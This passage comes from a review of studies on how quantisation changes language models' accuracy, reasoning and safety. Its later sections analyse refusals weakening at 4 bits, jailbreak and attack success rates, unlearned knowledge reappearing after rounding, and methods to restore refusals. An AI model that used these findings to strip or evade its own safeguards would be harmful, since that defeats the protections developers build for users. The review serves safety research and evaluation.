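Answers can also change for reasons other than quantisation. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured several of these on two models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion weights, which choose an answer from a fixed list. Restarting the program, switching to a different one or processing the questions in larger batches changed up to 0.92% of 2,400 answers at the same precision. The 8-bit Q8_0 files changed 0.88% of the smaller model's answers and 1.04% of the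 larger one's, while the 4-bit Q4_K_M files changed 5.79% and 3.50%. A tiny difference at 8 bits may therefore have little to do with rounding, but the 4-bit effects are well above this noise.

Percentages can also mislead. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits. Their 4-bit results on multiple-choice tests run from roughly no change to a loss of 19.7%. These are relative changes:

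change = (quantised score − original score) ÷ original score

BioMistral-7B, a medical model, fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, a loss of 4.2 points, or 19.7% of its original score. Med42-8B, another medical model, fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. It lost almost the same number of points, 4.1, but this was 6.8% of its original score because it started higher.

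The BioMistral result has a bigger problem. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model scored below that even before quantisation. Something other than a lack of medical knowledge was probably lowering the score, perhaps the format of the model's answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra also tried using medical exam questions instead of Wikipedia text as GPTQ's calibration data. Med42's score on the Indian questions then rose to 56.1%, about twice the 16-bit original's score, while its score on the US questions fell sharply to 26.6%. The 128 calibration samples are unlikely to have taught the model that much medicine. The study's 8-bit result is easier to accept, since the largest relative fall in any multiple-choice score was 1.9%, or 0.4 points.

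### Answer flips

An average score can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed counting these changes, which researchers call "flips". The Q4_K_M copy of Cloudflare's 27-billion-weight model got only six fewer questions right than the original, out of 31,275. However, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 436 of its answers had changed from right to wrong, so 430 had changed from wrong to right. About 135 more had changed from one wrong answer to another.

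A simple model explains most flips. Suppose the original scores its first choice higher than the alternative by a margin *m*, and rounding adds a random error to that margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the margin is three times σ, the chance is about 0.1%. When it is half of σ, the chance is 31%. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this formula on reward models, which score answers so that developers can rank them. In one group of these models, 96 to 98% of flips happened where the margin was less than twice σ, although the formula predicted more flips than actually occurred. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier work on 4-bit GPTQ with a similar result: the loss of confidence in the correct answer fell mostly on questions where the original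 was already unsure.

This may also be why flips tend to cancel out. When a model is nearly undecided between two answers, its first choice is not much more likely to be right than its second. *The Vulnerability Window* reports that 4-bit round-to-nearest quantisation changed 6.37% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions when it judged other models' answers. Of the changes that affected its accuracy, 94 lowered it and 96 raised it.

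Answers can also flip when someone lists the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order. Quantised models do this more often than the originals, but *Bits or permutations?* (2026) finds that lower accuracy is enough to explain it. The comparison replaces a random share *r* of the 16-bit model's answers with guesses, choosing *r* so that the accuracy matches that of the quantised model:

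r = (original accuracy − quantised accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − 0.25)

A fall from 65% to 61%, for example, gives *r* = 0.1. The two models in the experiment flipped less often than this baseline.

Even when good and bad flips balance out, someone who needs one particular answer can still get a bad flip, and they are unlikely to notice the difference. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version of a model. It was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

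### Bit width and rounding method

In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) varied the bit width, method and model in the same experiment. They used reasoning models, which write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The scores below are averages over six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, and "extra tokens" is the average increase in the length of the working.

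| Version | Qwen3-4B: score | Extra tokens | Qwen3-30B: score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5 | – | 74.8 | – |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 61.2 | 43% | 75.6 | 43% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | 8% | 74.1 | 14% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | 12% | 74.6 | 4% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 276% | 68.4 | 33% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 49% | 74.7 | 19% |

For the smaller model, the method mattered as much as the number of bits. Its 4-bit round-to-nearest copy scored lower than its 3-bit GPTQ copy. Its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies both scored within about a point of the original. The 30-billion-weight model kept its score in every quantised version except 3-bit AWQ.

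AWQ sometimes does better than GPTQ at 3 bits, though. With Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft, AWQ averaged 36.5 and GPTQ 28.3. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, and one had 30, so differences of a point or two between methods mean very little.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found a wider gap between two 4-bit copies of Qwen3-1.7B. They used HumanEval, which tests whether short programs written by the model work when run. The original solved 68 of the 164 problems (41.46%), the AWQ copy solved 63 (38.41%), and an INT4 copy made without AWQ solved only 15 (9.15%). The AWQ copy kept nearly all of the original's ability, so the INT4 result alone doesn't show that small models can't write code at 4 bits.

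Better methods can make up for fewer bits. Dadgarnia and colleagues used GSQ to reduce two Llama 3.1 models to 1.58 bits per weight, and the results scored higher on average than 2-bit versions made with the other methods that round one weight at a time.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The INT4 copy of Qwen3-1.7B that failed at programming did much better on multiple-choice tests, where its scores fell by at most 5.1 points. In these tests the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so it doesn't have to write anything. When it does write, an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues counted how often each version got stuck repeating itself on one set of prompts. The original did so in 3% of its answers, the AWQ copy in 8% and the INT4 copy in 42%.

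The multiple-choice results understate how much the model lost. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, the INT4 copy fell only 5.1 points, from 31.0% to 25.9%, but guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly all of its advantage over chance. A score that starts near chance can't fall much further, so a small drop doesn't show that the model is robust.

In their clinical study, Twagirayezu and Mitra found a similar contrast in a larger model. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2 points on the US exam questions but 11.4 points on HealthBench, a test of written replies in medical conversations. However, they had each model grade its own replies, so quantisation could have changed the grading as well as the replies.

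A quantised model can still write fluently after losing knowledge of what words mean. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 GGUF models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words. Each model was asked to define every word and, separately, to write sentences containing it. At Q2_K, the models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20 to 67% of their correct definitions. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, fell from 84% correct to 48%, but the share of its sentences that used the word fell only from 91% to 89%. The original defined "dirge" correctly as a mournful song, while the Q2_K copy described it as a misspelling of "dire" and wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe".

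The sentence task is easier because the prompt supplies the word, so some gap between the two tasks is expected. A comparison with 100 common words provides better evidence. Quantisation harmed definitions of rare words more than definitions of common ones in all eight models below 2 billion weights, and the difference was statistically significant in six. This suggests that quantisation first damages knowledge that appeared less often in the training data. Q4_K_M caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least a billion weights.

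Perplexity would not have shown which models were damaged. It rose by similar amounts in the Q2_K copies of Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7%), but the Granite copy lost 43.6% of its definitions and the Qwen copy lost only 3.6%.

### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, examined whether models' answers were right and how the models reached them. They tested each of five models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 2,000 questions at 32, 16 and 4 bits. The 4-bit copies used NF4, a format whose allowed values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. They then used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to sort the 30,000 written answers by kind of reasoning.

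Quantisation barely changed accuracy, but it changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Oladri and colleagues report a largest drop in accuracy of 3.1 points. The largest in their published table is 2.4, but the table omits the 16-bit scores and one of the 4-bit scores. In the 3-billion-weight Llama model, the share of wrong answers that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% at 32 bits to 78% at 4 bits. The share in which one early slip carried through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. The rise in skipped steps is the more reliable finding, because a second judging model agreed with 81% of the first's labels for skipped steps and none of its labels for early slips.

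They are less convincing in their other main claim, that 4-bit rounding changes how often small models give correct answers with missing or unverifiable reasoning. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the rate of such answers fell from 29.9% to 13.8% between 32 and 16 bits, then hardly moved at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding can't have caused the drop. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since two smaller models, with 7 billion weights each, showed no significant change. If fewer correct answers have gaps in their reasoning, that also sounds more like an improvement than a failure.

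### Longer reasoning

In the table above, round-to-nearest left the accuracy of the 30-billion-weight model intact but made its reasoning 43% longer. Longer reasoning can cancel out the speed gained from quantisation. Lian and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second from a common 4-bit format, yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one test at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits.

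*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined why quantised models lose capability, using five models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ made little difference. At 3 bits, AWQ cut the smallest model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average length of its working grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the model had found the right solution in its working but failed to settle on it. The 16-bit original did this in 19 of its 72 wrong answers.

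They then gave both versions the same text and compared the probabilities for the next token. The probabilities differed most at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. As with answer flips, the largest differences came where the original's prediction was uncertain. A slightly higher chance of writing "Wait" can make the model start another round of checking, and this can happen many times in one answer.

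Lotfi and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the scores of 50 such words as the model wrote. The model's working became 12 to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. So part of the ability that seems lost is still there, and a user can recover some of it without retraining. A standard test may therefore underestimate what a quantised model can do after a user adjusts it.

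Quantisation does not always make reasoning much longer. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantised copies of Qwen3-8B used only 2 to 3% more reasoning tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while ordinary variation between runs was about 19%. Lian and colleagues also found small changes on these problems. Their 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B used 1.6% more tokens and their AWQ copy 2.7% fewer. Their larger average increases come mostly from harder tests, 3-bit copies and round-to-nearest quantisation.

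### Long inputs and other languages

Most tests use short questions in English. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen2.5 models on longer tasks. Three of the five have more than 30 billion weights. The models had to find details hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and to write biographies and stories. Averaged over all tasks, scores fell by less than a point with either 8-bit method. At 4 bits, they fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4.

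The 4-bit losses grew with the length of the input. At 128,000 tokens they averaged as much as 23 points across the five models. Mekala and colleagues suspect that small errors in how a model encodes word positions add up over a long text, though they did not test this.

The search task was also run in 26 languages. With 4-bit methods, the models lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but with NF4 they lost 14 points in other widely written languages and 8.4 in languages with little text online. The smaller loss in languages with little text online is surprising if quantisation removes rare knowledge first.

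Automatic tests may miss some of the damage outside English. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which quantised models lost 1.7% on automatic tests in Japanese. When people judged the answers to realistic requests, the loss was 16.0%.

### Model size

Larger models usually lose less. In the vocabulary experiment, size was the best predictor of how well a model kept its definitions, and the larger model did better in five of the six families that allowed a comparison. Among the Q2_K copies of Qwen2.5, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 67% of its definitions and the 7-billion-weight model lost 4%, although the smallest, with half a billion weights, lost only 20%. Comparisons within a family are more informative than those between families because related models share much of their design and training. Lotfi and colleagues saw the same trend in reasoning. At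 the 3-bit AWQ setting that ruined their smallest model, the 14-billion-weight model lost only 4.0% of its average accuracy.

Larger models do not always lose less, however. Mekala and colleagues found that in the multilingual search task, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points under NF4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Averaged over all the tasks, the 70-billion-weight Llama lost 32 points and the 8-billion-weight version gained 0.6. Mekala and colleagues don't establish why. Comparing precisions within one model can show that rounding caused a loss, but not which feature of the model made it vulnerable. NF4 is the default 4-bit option in some widely used software, so users may get these losses without having chosen NF4.

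Much of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. These include all five models in the clinical study, both in *Jagged Robustness*, four of the five that Oladri and colleagues tested, and 25 of the 27 in the vocabulary study. The results apply directly to the many people who run models of this size on laptops, but they are a weaker guide to the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. The most direct evidence for models that large is the compressed Kimi-K2.5 from the previous section, which Dadgarnia and colleagues call close to lossless. They were testing their own method, and copies made with a simpler one may lose more capability.

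## Experiments on safety: refusals, bias and removed knowledge

A model's refusals depend on its weights, so rounding the weights could make it refuse less often. In most experiments, rounding to 8 bits barely changes how often a model refuses. At 4 bits, the refusal rate of models with 7 or 8 billion weights often falls by only a few percentage points in English, but some smaller models lose most of their refusals while still doing well on tests of quality. Several of the most alarming figures come from comparisons in which something besides the rounding also changed.

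### Chance and incoherent answers

In small tests, chance differences can look like damage from quantisation. Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and three quantised copies 300 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 300 from DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model goes along with requests to deceive someone. Another model judged the answers. The 16-bit original fulfilled 14.67% of the harmful requests, and the INT4 copy fulfilled 19.00%. The original went along with 42.67% of the deception requests, and the INT4 copy went along with 53.67%.

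They ran each test once and gave no margins of error, but these follow from the published rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates for two versions of a model and *n* is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

The standard error for deception is 4.1 points, so the rise of 11 points is 2.7 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would rarely produce it. For harmful requests the standard error is 3.1 points, so the rise of 4.33 points is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The AWQ copy fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original (11.00%), a difference of about the same size in the other direction. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both versions answered the same requests, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller. However, three copies and four tests make twelve comparisons, so it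 is more likely that at least one difference looks large by chance.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to have lost much more. In INT4, its rate of harmful fulfilment on 450 requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56%. But the INT4 copy got stuck repeating itself in 42% of these same answers, compared with 3% for the original. The copy's two shares add up to almost 120%, so the judge must have counted at least 19.6% of its answers as both incoherent and harmful. At most 58% can have been coherent and harmful, and for the original that share was already between 54% and 57%. Rounding therefore gave a user few extra usable answers, if any.

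Automatic judges can make even worse errors. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantised Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, after which it produced only invalid or irrelevant text. Two automatic classifiers nevertheless scored every answer as harmful, so the attack success rate rose from 5% on one test and 9% on the other to 100% on both. Al Hakim and colleagues excluded the quantised model from their later analysis.

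### Refusals can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantised model that still writes well can be assumed to have kept its refusals. It covered 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The versions included 11 AWQ and GPTQ files at 4 bits, and GGUF files down to Q2_K. One set of tests measured quality, partly by comparing the model's text with reference answers, and another measured refusals, truthfulness and bias.

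In nine versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality score changed by less than 2 points. These nine included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. A tenth version, the Q2_K copy of Mistral 7B, narrowly missed the quality limit. The table gives the change in refusals for all ten, in percentage points. A dash means no such version met the definition.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
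| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 | −13.6 (Q3_K_S) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 | – |
| Phi-2 | not tested | −55.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 | −11.4 (Q2_K) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | −12.3 (Q2_K) |

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of the sixth model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals, so a quality test would have caught the problem. Only Qwen2.5 7B seems to have largely kept its quality and refusals in both formats.

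GGUF files did much better at 4 bits and above. As measured by a judging model, refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points at both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files, and treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level with a reasonable record, but not as a guarantee of safety.

All the changes in refusals are multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 requests per version. The standard error of a difference is then at most 4.8 points, so even the loss of 12.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The way refusals were counted is a bigger concern. The losses in the table appear to come from a search for typical refusal phrases, and on one file this method and the judging model differed by 65 points. The judge also found large changes, up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so the worst losses are real. But it found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S file,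 which would remove the Q3_K_S copy of Llama 3.2 1B from the list. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers. Kadadekar reports that the second judge's labels changed none of the ten classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure.

AWQ and GPTQ did much worse than Q4_K_M at a similar number of bits, which is also odd because both usually preserve capability well. Their calibration text normally contains few harmful requests, so they may preserve ordinary writing while weakening refusals. However, Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in others, with a single baseline for each model. Differences between the programs, such as how they mark the start of a user's message, could explain part of the gap.

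Kadadekar also paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated the correlation within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Chance alone would produce nearly the same result, because if quality and safety were unrelated, the six models' correlations would all have the same sign in only one pairing out of 32 on average. The correlations give no reason to trust quality scores as a guide to refusals, but they don't show that the relationship really reverses from one model to another.

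The study has one author, uses automated judges throughout, and covers only single requests in English. It is strong evidence that small models can lose refusals without anyone noticing, but weak evidence about models with 70 billion weights or more.

### Rounding mixed with fine-tuning

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest losses, with an attack success rate of 0.3% for the 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4% for its 4-bit AWQ copy. These figures aren't comparable, because Chen and colleagues measured the copy under unusual sampling settings, which weaken the 16-bit model's refusals too. Sampling settings control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The table compares the versions under the same settings.

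| Sampling setting | 16 bits | AWQ, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| Average of all six settings | 24.6% | 34.6% | 36.4% |

The paper's text gives a rise from 29.8% to 42.4%, but that also combines two settings. At 4 bits, the like-for-like rise ranges from 4.5 to 17.3 points and averages about 12. For Gemma-7B, the average rose from 9.7% to 15.9%.

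A rise of 12 points is still substantial, but it is harder to interpret because the 8-bit copy did almost as badly as the 4-bit one. Rounding is far coarser at 4 bits, so something other than rounding error may have contributed. Another table in the paper lists much lower rates for AWQ copies of the same Llama model, 10.5% at 8 bits and 17.4% at 4 bits. When Al Hakim and colleagues tested a 4-bit AWQ copy of Gemma-7B on two other sets of harmful requests, its attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.0% on one and fell from 9.3% to 8.7% on the other.

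Only the AWQ results in *Q-resafe* isolate the effect of rounding, because the other three methods also involve fine-tuning, which can destroy refusals on its own. After training on ten harmful examples, the 4-bit copies of Llama-2 fulfilled 71 to 85% of harmful requests, but the unrounded 16-bit model reached 50% after the same kind of training. After training on harmless conversations, the 4-bit copies fulfilled 17 to 42%. Chen and colleagues give no figure for a 16-bit model trained on the same conversations, so we can't tell how much of this rounding caused. Some figures also differ between the text and the tables. For example, the figure for one Gemma copy trained on harmful examples is 67.3% in the text and 55.4% in the table.

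### Harmful medical requests

The clinical study by Twagirayezu and Mitra avoids this problem because its main comparison involves only GPTQ rounding. They gave five models 450 requests that would breach medical ethics. At 16 bits, the share refused ranged from 10.2% for Meditron-7B to 74.9% for the most cautious model, and these differences between models were far larger than any effect of rounding. Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B (which refused 30.9%) had medical training but no training to follow instructions, so little in their training would have led them to refuse.

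Rounding to 8 bits had no measurable effect on refusals. At 4 bits, the share of requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Twagirayezu and Mitra report this as a relative fall of 17.8%, but the absolute fall is 6.6 percentage points, or 2.1 standard errors. The 28.3% fall they report for Meditron is 2.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often after rounding.

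The Qwen result supports Kadadekar's main point, because the same copy lost almost no accuracy on medical exam questions. It is weaker evidence that the copy became more dangerous, because a keyword search identified the refusals, and an answer without a refusal phrase may still be useless to someone with bad intentions.

### Languages other than English

Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models. In English, no quantisation method changed the attack success rate by more than 3 points on either of two sets of harmful requests, excluding the broken Gemma copy. A third set, MultiJail, contains the same harmful questions in several languages. GPTQ at 4 bits did worst overall, and the table shows its effect on the share of safe answers.

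| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |

Most of these models were already much less safe in Korean and Arabic, and rounding made this worse. LLM.int8() and an 8-bit floating-point format changed no figure by more than 4 points. Some of the drop may come from nonsensical answers rather than compliance, since the judge labelled invalid answers separately and they didn't count as safe. This is a real possibility for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on an English multiple-choice safety test also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% with GPTQ.

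### Bias

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantisation "consistently" degrades fairness as well as safety, but the changes in their tables are smaller and less regular than this suggests. CrowS-Pairs, for example, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, and the ideal score is 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.1% at 16 bits, 66.1% with GPTQ and 64.3% with AWQ. On StereoSet, a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B's combined score for fairness and language ability rose under all five methods.

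One of the largest changes was on a test of whether a model recognises abusive comments equally well whichever group they mention. Gemma-7B's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 when quantised with AWQ. But ranking comments at random would score 0.5, so Gemma was already failing at the task before quantisation.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested bias, using 300 multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 42% to 39% in INT4 and rose to 44% with AWQ, but both changes are within one standard error. Al Hakim and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and reported equally mixed results. Gonçalves and Strubell found in 2023 that quantisation could reduce some kinds of social bias, while two studies from 2025 found that it could increase or reduce bias.

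### Why earlier studies disagree

The same review found no agreement on how quantisation affects refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) reported that post-training quantisation can weaken safety training, and that larger models behaved more consistently across methods than smaller ones. Kumar and colleagues (2024, not the team behind the precision scaling laws) found that heavy quantisation made models easier to jailbreak, but moderate quantisation sometimes made them harder. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or accidentally strengthen it.

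Different models, methods and test questions explain some of this disagreement. Extra refusals are also not always an improvement. A damaged model may refuse more because it no longer distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one that contains an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Researchers can tell this damage from an improvement only if they also test harmless requests, and many of these studies report only refusals of harmful ones.

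### Removed knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model, such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous technical information. This process, called unlearning, usually means training the model further to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve everything else. Rounding can partly reverse it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities. With these methods, models retained 21% of the supposedly unlearned information before rounding, and their 4-bit copies retained 83% on average. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as "up to 83%", although the original figure is an average.

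The arithmetic of rounding suggests a reason. Because unlearning tries to leave other abilities alone, it moves each weight very little. If it moves a weight by a small amount δ and the rounding step is *s*, then

chance that the weight rounds to a different value ≈ |δ| ÷ s

With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.310 to 0.312 still rounds to 0.3. If 0.002 is a typical change, about 98% of the weights round to the same values as in the model before unlearning, which still had the knowledge. At 8 bits the steps are one-eighteenth the size, so about 36% of the weights would round differently, and quantisation should undo less of the unlearning.

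This can't be the whole explanation. The 2% of weights that do change move by a full step, 50 times as far as intended, so the average change over many weights is the same as before rounding. But rounding also adds a lot of noise, which may destroy a small, finely tuned adjustment. Zhang and colleagues proposed unlearning with a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. This moves the weights further but risks harming the model's other abilities.

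A developer of an open-weight model who tests unlearning only at 16 bits may miss knowledge that reappears in 4-bit copies. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data avoids this problem, because rounding can't restore something the model never learned.

### Possible causes of lost refusals

Quantisation methods usually aim to reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary text, where a model rarely has reason to refuse. Wee and colleagues blame this goal for quantised models drifting back towards their state before safety training, because a small average error on ordinary text can hide large errors on the few tokens that safety training changed.

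The researchers tested several methods that round both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone, and measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. They argue that perplexity is a misleading guide to safety, but their figures for Llama-3.1-8B only partly support this.

| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy on general tasks | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
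| 16-bit original | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive method of Wee and colleagues | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

Among the five existing methods in the table, the lower the perplexity, the higher the safety score. General accuracy also rises as perplexity falls, so part of the safety loss is probably an ordinary loss of capability. The last row is the only exception, with slightly higher perplexity than OSTQuant but a better safety score.

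Kadadekar looked inside the models for a cause of the lost refusals. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal state that differs between requests it refuses and requests it answers. This direction stayed almost the same as in the original in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would be identical). Even the copies that lost most of their refusals showed this similarity, so a change in the direction can't explain the losses. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was also true in the copies that kept their refusals.

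The wording of refusals was more informative. An aligned model tends to open its refusals with a few stock phrases. In the damaged copies, the openings varied more and the refusal-like answers were longer. Kadadekar combined four such measures into an index that flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised ones. Kadadekar used the same 45 versions to build the index, so it may do less well on other models. A developer could still use it to decide which copies to test first.

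### Repairs

Several teams have tried to preserve or restore refusals during quantisation. Their methods help people who want a safe model but don't stop anyone who wants one without refusals.

Wee and colleagues change the goal of the optimisation. Their contrastive alignment loss compares the quantised model with two 16-bit versions, one before and one after safety training:

loss = KL(after ‖ quantised) − 0.75 × KL(before ‖ quantised)

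KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimising the loss pulls the quantised model towards the safety-trained version and pushes it away from the earlier one. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model gives the highest probabilities, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two 16-bit versions. Without this restriction, pushing strongly away from the earlier version made the model's perplexity rise drastically. The method uses ordinary calibration text and took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B on one data-centre chip, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant.

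It recovered about half of the SafetyBench loss that OSTQuant left in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.3 points in Qwen2-7B, where 2.6 points were still missing. SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, not whether it refuses a request. In experiments by Al Hakim and colleagues, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 42 points on SafetyBench but fulfilled only 1.3 points more harmful requests on one of their English tests. So a better SafetyBench score may not mean more refusals.

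Al Hakim and colleagues protect the weights that matter most for safety and fairness by leaving them at 16 bits. To find them for safety, they calculate

score = (sensitivity on harmful requests) − β × (sensitivity on ordinary text)

The sensitivity of a weight is the average squared gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's output. The method adds this to a similar score for fairness. Protection works well in English. On one test, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 6.1% at 16 bits, 6.0% with plain AWQ and 4.3% with protection.

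The method's drawback is file size. The default setting keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, which averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. A plain 8-bit file is smaller, and 8-bit rounding caused little harm in the same study. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. The attack success rate was still only 4.8% at that setting, although accuracy on SafetyBench fell by 2.7 points.

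Protecting weights should at best preserve the 16-bit model's behaviour, so some of the gains need another explanation. In Korean, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 15.2% of the time at 16 bits and 66.1% with protected weights. The Arabic figure, 89.101%, is identical for Llama and Qwen, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to AWQ. This lowered Llama-2's average attack success rate at 4 bits from 36.4% to 25.0%, almost exactly the original's level. For copies whose quantisation involves fine-tuning, they add a round of safety training. The 16-bit model and the quantised copy answer the same prompts, and the training teaches the copy to prefer the 16-bit model's answers while changing only the weights most important for safety. In one test this cut attack success to 1.8% after 1.2 hours of computing on a graphics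 chip. When only the top 20% of weights could change, the rate was 13.9%. This safety training goes beyond quantisation without retraining, and it requires access to a model that still refuses.

*Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning for a special purpose has weakened them. The method does this during quantisation, which whoever fine-tuned the model will probably do anyway, and requires no further fine-tuning. It took under 40 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs.

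## Surveys of public downloads: quantised copies and copies without safeguards

In 2025 about one in eight downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face was of a quantised model, up from roughly one in 90 in 2023. Most quantised files work, but public registries don't show whether anyone tested them, and users normally can't verify that a copy was made from the original weights without other changes. People have also published thousands of copies deliberately modified so that they no longer refuse requests. Researchers can count these copies and their downloads, but they know very little about what people do with them.

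### How many downloads are quantised

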